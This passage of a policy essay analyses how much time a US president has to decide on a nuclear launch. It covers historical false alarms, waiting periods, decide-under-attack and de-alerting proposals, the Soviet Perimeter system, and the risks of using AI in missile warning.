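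The two estimates probably differ because Blair starts counting before that check has ended. In his timeline, the radars may not confirm the attack until minute 15. A president who waited for their report before deciding would have two minutes left, close to Lewis's figure. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed the president had three to seven minutes, according to a memoir by Robert Gates quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

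Missiles launched from submarines near the coast leave even less time. In the 1960s, the US system for detecting them could give three to seven minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive. Such an attack could reach Washington before the briefing in Blair's timeline had started. Blair adds that cruise missiles from stealthy submarines would probably reach their targets undetected.

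India and Pakistan have even less time than the United States and Russia, because they are neighbours. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 680 kilometres apart. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path covers a distance d in

time = √(2d ÷ g) ≈ 370 seconds

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That is just over six minutes. Engine burn adds a little, and a launch closer to the border takes less. With the American procedure, the missile would land before anyone had briefed the leader, so a waiting period could hardly make launch on warning less practical than it already is. Both countries also have less need for it, since they keep most of their land-based missiles on mobile launchers that are harder to find than a silo.

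### What a waiting period would do

Suppose the United States required a minimum wait of w minutes between the recommendation, at minute 10, and the president's order. The president deliberates during the wait and decides when it ends. He then needs half a minute to give his decision and prove his identity. On Blair's figures, another 9.5 minutes pass before the last missile leaves its silo:

last silo launch = 10 + w + 0.5 + 9.5 = 20 + w

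The first missile leaves five minutes before the last, at minute 15 + w.

| Length of wait | Silo missiles leave | Compared with the first impacts, at 27–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Minutes 20–25 | All leave in time |
| 7 minutes | Minutes 22–27 | The last leave as the first warheads may arrive |
| 10 minutes | Minutes 25–30 | More than half may be too late |
| 15 minutes | Minutes 30–35 | None leaves before the first impacts |

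In Blair's timeline, the president already takes seven minutes to decide, so a seven-minute wait would only prevent a faster decision. A wait of more than about seven minutes would end after the earliest impacts, and a fifteen-minute wait would effectively remove the option of launching the silo missiles on warning.

These limits are less fixed than they look. The first warheads might hit a command post or a naval base, leaving most silos intact for a few more minutes. They might also hit the links that carry the launch order, in which case even undamaged silos would be unusable.

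When a waiting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If it started only after the president had given his order, at minute 17.5, it would add to the time he spent deliberating. A five-minute wait would then delay the silo launches to minutes 27–32. If the missiles left at an even rate, between none and about 60% of them would launch before the first impacts. The same wait would cause no delay if it started with the recommendation, because it would run while the president deliberated.

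Drafters may still prefer to put the wait after the order, so that other people have a chance to object. At present, Lewis says, nobody can countermand the order once it has gone out, so their objections could not stop it. James Winnefeld's proposal to decide under attack would change this by delaying the launch for hours.

Submarines could still launch after a much longer wait. In Blair's timeline, they begin launching only after the first impacts, and the bombers start firing eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch. A long wait would therefore mean losing the silo missiles that the attack destroys, but the president could still retaliate as long as he or a successor could reach the forces.

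### American false alarms

Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of telephone conference that the US warning system used in 1980. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at an unclear detection. If the commander of NORAD, which assessed the warnings, thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the president.

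From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences, roughly two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. They held four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. The duty officers therefore rejected nearly all the false alarms before they reached anyone senior.

The first of the four came at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. A West Coast radar indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar was tracking part of an old rocket about to fall out of orbit. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was on the call and wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The duty officer considered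 bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary but did not, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. Odom thought the president could have joined the call instantly but would have had no firm basis for a decision.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack used for testing appeared on NORAD's live display, showing more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the failure to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at other command posts received data directly from the satellites and radars, and saw within a minute that it showed no missiles. The conference called to assess the alarm rejected it in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD's own assessment took eight minutes.

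By then ten fighter aircraft had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists has written that missile crews also went on their highest alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but a top-secret memorandum written within two weeks of the event seems the better evidence.

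The alarm of 14 March 1980 began when Soviet submarines fired real missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. The possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once the trackers could see that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka.

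A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, then learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch.

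Officers at every command post rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference automatically set off preparations for the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off, and the plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. Three days later, engineers trying to reproduce the fault succeeded, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

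The call that woke Brzezinski probably belongs to the June 1980 alarm. According to Gates, Odom phoned him at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation before calling Carter. One minute before he planned to make that call, Odom rang again to report that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the episode to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, as do the false readings in those weeks. *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper (Budura, 1980), reports that the readings jumped to counts like 200 and 2,000.

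Brzezinski had in effect given himself a waiting period, and it worked because new information arrived in time. But he came close to giving the president a false report and recommending retaliation.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported a missile launch from Montana, followed by four more. The computers rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket engines, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

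Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he decided in less than five minutes but was sure only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he put the odds of a false alarm at 50-50 and said that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting.

Petrov doubted the alert for three reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he was suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks so easily, and he knew that other operators had seen no missiles. Russia Matters identifies these operators as the crews of ground-based radars. If so, he could infer little from their seeing nothing after five minutes, since American ground radars need at least ten minutes to detect missiles coming the other way. He could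 also have been wrong about the size of an attack, because a small strike on Moscow might have come before a larger one.

It is much less certain that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, and other command posts would have assessed it before it reached the political leaders. The BBC states that Soviet protocol was to retaliate, but Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, says in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. In 1983 the Soviet Union had likewise organised its forces mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but if he had made the wrong one, others would probably have had time to correct it.

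Supporters of human control over nuclear weapons often use Petrov's story. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* retells it while covering an American proposal of February 2023 to keep people involved in all actions critical to nuclear use. The story shows how a reviewer can help when he knows the system's flaws, as Petrov did from working on its software. It is less encouraging about reviewers in general, because Petrov believed that his colleagues, who had trained to follow orders, would have passed the alarm on.

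In the last of these cases, on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The rocket flew like a Trident missile launched from an American submarine. The Russian military had been studying the possibility that a single high-altitude explosion would blind its radars before a larger attack. Within minutes, officers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

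President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin at all and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. The war in Chechnya had made the army look weak, so Yeltsin had a reason to remind the world of the briefcase. Even in the more alarming accounts, he waited and the radar crews kept tracking.

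### Time, sensors or judgment

| Alarm | Time until officers rejected it | How far up it went | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | Minutes | Threat assessment conference | No second radar confirmed it, and the impact time passed |
| 9 November 1979 | Under 6 minutes | Threat assessment conference | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| 14 March 1980 | 5 minutes | Threat assessment conference | More tracking |
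| 3 June 1980 | Minutes | Threat assessment conference, probably Brzezinski | Sensors showed nothing, and the counts made no sense |
| 26 September 1983 | Under 5 minutes, with certainty after 23 | General Staff | Petrov's judgment, then the absence of explosions |
| 25 January 1995 | Minutes | Disputed | More tracking |

In most of these cases, a second source of data showed whether the alarm was real. Time helped because it allowed that data to arrive or the first sensor to track more of the flight. The response to the 1983 alarm depended most on one man's judgment. Officers in the American cases also used judgment, but they could compare the alarm with other information from the system.

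Officers judged each of the American alarms false within minutes, although in Budura's chronology the last conference of 3 June 1980 ended about half an hour after the first false reading. None of these alarms reached the president, so requiring him to wait would not have affected them. A required wait would matter if an error got past the duty officers, for example if a fault or an intruder produced the same false picture on the satellites and the radars, but no known alarm involved such an error.

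The record is also a biased sample, because a list compiled in peacetime can't include a false alarm that started a nuclear war. If each of these six alarms had carried a 10% risk of war, there would still have been about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that all six ended peacefully. At a 1% risk, the chance would have been about 94%. Six peaceful outcomes are therefore too few to show which risk is closer to the truth. The real risk may well have been lower than either, since nobody is known to have come close to ordering a launch, but outsiders know little about false alarms in Russia and almost nothing about any in China.

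In the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same failures could have had worse consequences during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Engineers could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and Brown told Carter that a malfunction might someday cause another false alert. Congressional auditors testified some four years after these alarms that false events were still occurring, according to the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

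The controllers had quickly recognised the data as false, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just afterwards. Officers who have spent ten minutes hunting for a faulty chip may take the next warning for another false alarm.

### The dispute over "hair-trigger" alert

Admiral Charles Richard, then the head of Strategic Command, rejected the common criticism that US missiles are on hair-trigger alert, saying this is "not a thing", according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He compared the missiles to cars in a driveway, which are ready to go but don't drive off by themselves. A crew must decode and authenticate an order, target the missile and unlock it before it can launch.

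This is a good answer to the fear of an accidental or unauthorised launch, but it does not deal with a president who gives a valid order because of a false warning. The crews would authenticate that order and carry it out. The critics' phrase "hair trigger" has encouraged people to confuse the two dangers, because it suggests a gun that goes off when bumped.

In reply to the second fear, the Heritage Foundation says the president need not launch and can ride out the attack if the data are unclear. That is true, and consistent with Blair's timeline. Peter Huessy, who supports the land-based missiles, points out in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* that Hart and Goldwater found no evidence that the United States had been close to war. The senators wrote that people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable step.

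A president who is free to wait might still choose to launch. He would have a few minutes, a recommendation from a senior commander and a warning that hundreds of his missiles were about to be destroyed. Before he had confirmed the attack, Brzezinski had decided that the United States must retaliate.

The Heritage Foundation also argues that a real attack would probably come during mounting tension or a conventional war, which makes a false alarm an unlikely scenario. An alarm on a quiet day is easier to dismiss, but false alarms can also happen during a crisis, when they are harder to dismiss. Petrov's false alarm came a few weeks after the Soviet air force shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very bad.

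If the president would wait whenever he was unsure, a law requiring him to wait would change little in practice. Its main drawback would be weaker deterrence. An enemy who knew that the silo missiles could not be launched for an hour could plan to destroy them all, without the uncertainty that Scher described. A rule that delayed the launch order only until ground radars confirmed the satellite warning would preserve most of that uncertainty, because confirmation arrives by minute 15, according to Blair's figures. The rule would also have to cover an attack that destroyed the radars first, and keeping the missiles in their silos would then be the safer default.

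## Ways to gain time in nuclear decisions

In the defence act for 2019, Congress ordered a study of how to give the president more time to decide about using nuclear weapons. The House had wanted a narrower study of how to reduce the role of launch on warning, but it compromised with the Senate. The Pentagon gave the work to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the government. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, interviewed 33 experts, including former heads of Strategic Command, and tried out their ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises. They describe four ways to relieve the pressure on a president:

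- Gain more time, for example by noticing an enemy's preparations before any missile leaves the ground.
- Use the available time better, for example by rehearsing.
- Reduce the need to decide quickly, mainly by having forces that would survive an attack.
- Remove the option of deciding quickly.

They favour the first three and advise against removing the option. They also distinguish three circumstances in which a president might want to use nuclear weapons promptly.

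| Reason to act quickly | Time available | Likelihood, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| To restore deterrence after an enemy has used nuclear weapons, probably in a regional war | Hours or a few days | The most likely of the three |
| To destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it fires them | Minutes to hours, often unclear | Most likely against a country with a modest arsenal, such as North Korea |
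| To fire US weapons before an attack destroys them or cuts them off from command | Minutes | The least likely, but the most dangerous |

Most public debate is about the last row, which includes launch on warning. After a nuclear strike in a regional war, a president could spend an hour finding out what had happened and still respond in time.

### Earlier warning and better preparation

Better missile sensors would add little time for a decision. Chambers and colleagues say that in a large attack even perfect detection would give the president only a few extra seconds or minutes, because the missiles' flight time limits the total time available.

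Some see promise in watching for signs that an attack is being prepared, such as unusual movements of nuclear forces or intercepted orders. During the Cold War, American analysts followed the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces closely enough to notice a change, but that capability has since declined. Unusual activity doesn't prove that an attack is coming, but spotting it can give officials time to get the right advisers to a secure phone hours before the president needs them.

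Preparation is also cheap. Most of the people who would advise the president have had very little exposure to the process. The study recommends regular exercises for them and a handbook on each nuclear-armed adversary, and it rates this kind of improvement as the best value for money. That seems right, especially since Blair noted that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time. But rehearsal mostly teaches a president his options, and it gives him no extra evidence on whether the missiles on the screen exist.

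### Why the study would keep the fast option

The study defends prompt launch mainly with Scher's argument that an enemy can't be certain of destroying missiles that may be launched before its warheads land. It adds that Russia would want to be confident that the president would back down after a first strike, and would be less confident if he might launch hundreds of weapons within minutes. Secretly giving up the option would preserve this uncertainty only until the secret leaked.

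Chambers and colleagues also say that the United States does not rely on launching under attack, and that a president would feel strong pressure to do so only during a massive strike that seemed likely to succeed. They call both such a strike and a massive launch on a false warning extremely unlikely. The benefit and the danger of launching under attack therefore depend on events that have never happened, and the unclassified study does not quantify either.

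Suppose, using invented numbers, that the option lowers the yearly chance of a massive Russian attack by 1 in 100,000 but adds a 1 in 50,000 chance of a launch on a false warning. It would then cause more wars than it prevents. If the two numbers were swapped, it would be worth keeping. The team acknowledges that many of its conclusions are subjective, and its conclusion about this option has to be.

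### Ordering now and launching later

Under launch on warning, the president has to launch within minutes or do nothing. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) proposes that the president could also order a response that takes place a few hours later, which he calls "decide under attack". James Winnefeld is a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

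The submarines, any bombers already in the air and the surviving silo missiles would carry out the order. If no warheads landed, the president would cancel it. If the attack was real and he survived, he could let the order stand or change it based on the damage. If he died, the response would go ahead.

Winnefeld sets out four cases, depending on whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. The last column of the table shows what his proposal would change.

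| | President launches at once | President does not launch | President gives a delayed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | US forces retaliate | The attack may kill the president or destroy the command system before he can respond | US forces retaliate hours later, even if he is dead |
| The warning is false | The United States starts a nuclear war by mistake | A close call | He cancels the order |

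The proposal addresses a president's fear of waiting too long. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he has less reason to risk launching on a false warning. A few hours should be plenty to find out whether a warning is false. In Blair's timeline, the first warheads from Russia land within half an hour, so a false alarm about such an attack would usually be obvious within the hour.

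Some people argue that bombers already provide this option, because their crews can turn back. Winnefeld replies that bombers make up only a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and might not survive or stay in contact.

Winnefeld would keep the option of immediate launch for a president who is certain of the attack. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, would replace that option because they think its mere availability pushes a president towards haste. Their argument is better, because Winnefeld's version helps a president who is unsure but not one who is certain and wrong. In Robert Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate against a missile attack that was not happening.

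### If nobody is left to cancel

Decide under attack is a waiting period after which an order takes effect unless someone cancels it. The obvious danger is that a president gives a delayed order because of a false warning and then nobody can cancel it.

Winnefeld accepts this risk but considers it tiny, because it requires a false warning, a presidential order and then the loss of either the whole command system or the president with no successor at hand. That reasoning is sound if the failures are independent, but Falcone and colleagues describe an attacker who causes them together by faking the same warning on several systems to provoke an order and then cutting communications. They respond that the delay leaves time to find another channel, and that more channels would still work than after a real attack. A conventional war could also connect the failures, since damage to satellites might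 both confuse the warning systems and cut communications.

There is another problem, which is that a president would probably give a delayed order much more readily than an immediate one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 false warnings reach presidents who can only launch at once or do nothing, and that they launch in five cases. With the extra choice, they launch at once in only one case but give a delayed order in 60. If c is the chance that cancellation fails, the expected number of mistaken launches is

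1 + 60c

This is lower than five only if c is below about 6.7%.

A delayed launch order can outlast the command system only if the crews already have it, so a cancellation must reach every crew. If each of ten submarine crews has a 1% chance of missing the cancellation, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. At 0.1% per crew, the total falls to about 1%. The lower figure may be realistic because headquarters could repeat the message for hours, but it would have to be tested with real submarines before anyone relied on it.

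A safer default would block the launch until the president or a successor confirmed it. But the United States could then no longer guarantee retaliation if nobody with authority could reach the forces. A compromise would let crews act without confirmation only if they also had evidence of nuclear explosions on American soil. US satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, although Hays writes in *On the Precipice* (2026) that efforts to modernise this system have lagged. The evidence would also have to reach the crews when other communications had failed.

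Britain deals with the same problem by letting the prime minister decide in advance. Each new prime minister writes letters telling submarine captains what to do if all communications are lost. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

### Making the weapons slower to launch

De-alerting builds the waiting period into the hardware. A president who believes a false warning can waive a written rule, but if the warheads have been removed from the missiles, he still has to wait for crews to put them back. The table gives rough times for some steps people have proposed or governments have already taken. The crew numbers and working speeds are illustrative assumptions.

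| Step | Time to undo it |
|---|---|
| Aim missiles at the open ocean | Almost none, since crews can quickly load new targets |
| Turn a safety switch in each silo so that the engine can't ignite | About 16 hours for 400 missiles, if 50 crews each need two hours per silo |
| Store bombs away from the bombers | Hours to a day or more |
| Keep submarines out of range of their targets | About two days to cover 1,800 kilometres at 20 knots |
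| Remove the warheads from silo missiles | About 40 days for 400 missiles, if ten crews each refit one a day |

The United States already aims its missiles at the ocean so that an accidental launch would hit water. This does not protect against a mistaken order, because the crews would enter the real targets before launching.

Using the safety switch is probably the most practical step for the silo missiles. Maintenance crews already use it to make a missile safe while they work in the silo, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has proposed leaving it in the safe position. There is a precedent for acting quickly, without waiting for a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took the bombers and 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later, including for some 500 Soviet missiles.

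### The race to restore readiness

Critics of de-alerting worry most about what would happen in a crisis. Suppose Russia and the United States have both switched off their silo missiles, and Russia needs 10 hours to restore its own while the United States needs 16. If both start at the same moment, Russia's missiles will be ready six hours before the American ones. Russian leaders might be tempted to attack during those six hours. American leaders can foresee this, so they would want to start restoring their missiles early, and the Russians might take that as preparation for a first strike.

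Chambers and colleagues give this as a main reason for rejecting the idea, as did the Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review. They add that a race would bring nuclear weapons into a crisis sooner. They also expect crews who no longer stand ready every day to lose some skill, making mistakes more likely when the missiles went back on alert.

Supporters of de-alerting can fairly reply that Russia would gain from those six hours only if it thought that destroying the silo missiles would decide the war. A switched-off missile is no easier to destroy than a ready one, because it sits in the same silo, although the president can't fire it on warning. An attack would still leave the American submarines at sea, and they could retaliate.

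Supporters of switching off silo missiles can also point out that both sides already raise their readiness in a crisis. Chambers and colleagues themselves recommend planning to send more submarines to sea and put bombers on higher alert. Those steps could also alarm Russia, but they make the submarines and bombers harder to destroy, whereas switching a silo missile back on protects it only if the president then launches it on warning of an attack.

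Finally, governments could choose steps that take both sides equally long to undo, which would shrink the lead. Each government would need a way to check that the other had complied. Chambers and colleagues agree that de-alerting would be much more attractive if Russia did it too, but say Russia has shown little interest.

The objection seems weak for the United States, which keeps many of its warheads on submarines at sea. It is stronger for Russia, which relies more on land-based missiles and keeps most of its mobile nuclear forces in garrison or in port in peacetime. The loss of crew skill is probably manageable, since American bomber crews have trained without daily nuclear alert since 1991.

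### How much would survive a first strike?

A president can wait if he will still be able to retaliate afterwards. The United States has about 400 silo missiles with one warhead each. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of these missiles would probably survive a first strike.

A rough calculation shows what that requires. The standard formula for the chance that a working warhead destroys a silo is

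P = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ CEP)²)

where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and CEP (circular error probable) is the radius around the target within which half of all warheads land. If the two are equal, P is 50%. If R is one and a half times the CEP, P is 79%, and if it is twice the CEP, P is 94%. Multiplying P by the share of warheads that work gives the overall chance of success. If Russia aimed two warheads at each silo, and their failures were independent, the survivors would be as follows.

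| Chance that each warhead destroys its silo | Survivors out of 400 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 70% | 36 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 30% | 196 |

Hundreds of missiles would survive such an attack only if each warhead had about a 70% chance of failing or Russia used fewer warheads. With one warhead per silo and a 50% chance of success, for example, 200 missiles would survive. The simulations may be right, but the result depends heavily on Russian accuracy and reliability, which outsiders can only estimate.

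The argument for waiting holds even if fewer missiles survive. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated that the United States usually has eight to ten missile submarines at sea, each with about 90 warheads. Eight would carry about 720, more than all the silo missiles put together. Chambers and colleagues see no credible threat to submarines on patrol at present. Russia would also have emptied many of its silos in the attack, leaving fewer military targets. Falcone and colleagues cite an analysis that concluded the United States would then have more warheads per target than before the strike.

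Survivable weapons do not remove all the pressure to launch quickly, because the president may fear that he or his communications with his forces will not survive. He might then launch while he still can, even with hundreds of warheads safe under the sea. Chambers and colleagues therefore recommend stronger communications as well as survivable weapons, since a president who trusts that a successor could reach the submarines has much less reason to hurry.

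The Obama administration also considered a mobile land-based missile, which could gain decision time because an attacker could not simply aim at a known location. But mobile missiles would be expensive, and Americans have long disliked having nuclear weapons moved around near their homes.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union tried to make waiting safer with a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

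1. Someone switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, using radiation, ground shocks and air pressure.
3. If they found any, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

A Soviet leader who doubted a warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, because a real attack would bring retaliation even if it killed him. Perimeter resembled "decide under attack" in this way, but its trigger was stricter. A false satellite picture could not set it off, because it also required an explosion, lost communication with the leadership, and a person's final decision.

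The officer in the bunker would have had little information beyond what the system gave him, and would probably have assumed the worst. An accident with a Soviet warhead during a communications failure could have looked to him like an American attack.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could do little to deter the United States. Its main value was reassuring Soviet leaders. Some Americans want a similar system for deterrence. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated response based on AI. Submarines seem a better answer because they also survive a surprise attack but don't require a machine to judge whether one has happened.

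### Experiments on automated threats

A system that lets leaders wait can also be used to prevent them from waiting. A government could announce that a computer will launch nuclear weapons if an opponent crosses some line. This threat might be easier to believe than one that a leader must carry out, because the computer would launch even if the risk of retaliation made it irrational to do so.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Putin kept control in one form of this threat, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian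 sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

| Date | Participants | Design |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | Each read one of the explicit threats, which stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | The same, without the sentence about who would make the final decision |
| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | The milder wording, with each member reading both explicit threats |

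In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft anyway fell from 54% to 45%.

Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer, rather than Putin, was in charge. With the computer in charge, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% when he kept control.

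The first experiment was also the easiest test, because it told people outright that a computer would decide. Across all three experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence for an added effect of automation as "somewhat inconsistent". That guarded description is safer to rely on than their later article for a general audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), which states more simply that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down.

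Participants also learned from British and American intelligence that the system really was switched on. A real government would find that hard to prove, and its opponents might suspect a bluff. Survey answers may also differ from what a cabinet would do while Estonia was under attack.

Even a modest effect would be worrying because the imagined system reacts to sensors that may have mistaken a flock of birds or a civilian aircraft for a strike, whereas Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion. Members of the public thought that automation made an accident more likely, but the members of Parliament did not. If real leaders share the parliamentarians' view, they may underestimate the risk of an accident, which is the main danger of such a system.

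### Can AI add minutes to the warning?

Some analysts hope that AI can give leaders more time by sorting warning data faster. Hays, for example, suggests that AI could make the data clearer and so allow longer discussions among more people.

US programmes are moving in this direction. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, announced plans for a tool to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections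 that analysts might miss.

Congress stated in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the need for people to act before a launch. According to Hays, as of January 2026 the United States had not explicitly decided to put AI into the most critical steps of nuclear command.

In Blair's timeline, a satellite detects the launch in minute 1 and warning teams report in minute 4, so instant analysis by AI would save at most three minutes at that step. It would not speed up the reports from ground radars, which have to wait for the missiles to rise above the horizon. Most of the remaining time before the briefing is spent getting people onto a call.

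Saving three minutes would still be valuable. If the president received his briefing in minute 7 rather than minute 10, he could deliberate for ten minutes instead of seven, and the last silo missile would still leave in minute 27. But commanders could also use the saved time to launch sooner. If the president still took only seven minutes, the last missile would leave in minute 24, with a better chance of escaping the attack. Cotton's word "accelerate" could describe either use. A rule could reserve the saved time for deliberation by setting a minimum time between the briefing and the order, and lengthening it whenever the analysis became faster.

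The time gained may not last, either. Chambers and colleagues warn that advanced cruise missiles and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons are harder to detect, which could shorten warning time by more than better software adds.

Overreliance is a further risk. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to assess a warning. He used to check the raw sensor data, but the new system shows him only a conclusion. Because attacks are so rare, such a system would keep correctly reporting that there was none. That record would be very little evidence of how it would perform in a real attack, but they warn that it could convince operators the system was more accurate than it is.

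Confidence scores don't solve this. Engineers can use satellite observations of thousands of test flights and space launches to test whether software recognises a rocket, but not whether it recognises a nuclear attack on the United States. Nobody can therefore check that a score of 99% would be right 99% of the time. Simulated attacks are only as realistic as the intelligence used to design them. Falcone and colleagues point out that a system trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. Agahi adds that a system may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat.

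Combining data can also undermine an existing safeguard. US procedures require two sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, to confirm an attack. If the same software processes both and produces one answer for the president, a single error could distort both readings. Officers should be able to see each sensor's data before the software combines it.

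AI seems more useful for finding faults. Agahi suggests that it could spot unusual sensor readings that point to broken equipment. In June 1980, software that compared the warning display with the sensors could have flagged the mismatch immediately, with little or no need for AI. A mistake by such a tool would also do less harm, as long as officers treated its alert as a reason to check and never as permission to ignore a warning.

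## Requiring Congress to approve nuclear first use

De-alerting, better warning and a decide-under-attack policy would all leave the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president alone. Some members of Congress want to require the president to get congressional approval before using nuclear weapons first. This waiting period would have no fixed length, and the strike would stay blocked indefinitely if Congress never voted for it.

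According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, and neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule him. This applies to first use as well as retaliation, since the United States has never adopted a policy of no first use. In 2021, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch order but not the chain of command. He would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed.

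The rule that only the president can order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on the military. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. The army expected to have a third bomb ready in about a week, and its chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". In 1948, President Truman refused to give the military custody of the bombs because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

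Most cases of nuclear first use fall outside the usual argument for leaving the decision to the president alone, which is that one person can respond to a missile attack faster than several can. Knight-Boyle notes that a president who wakes the military to order a strike is under no time pressure, unlike one the military wakes because missiles are on their way.

### Could the military refuse?

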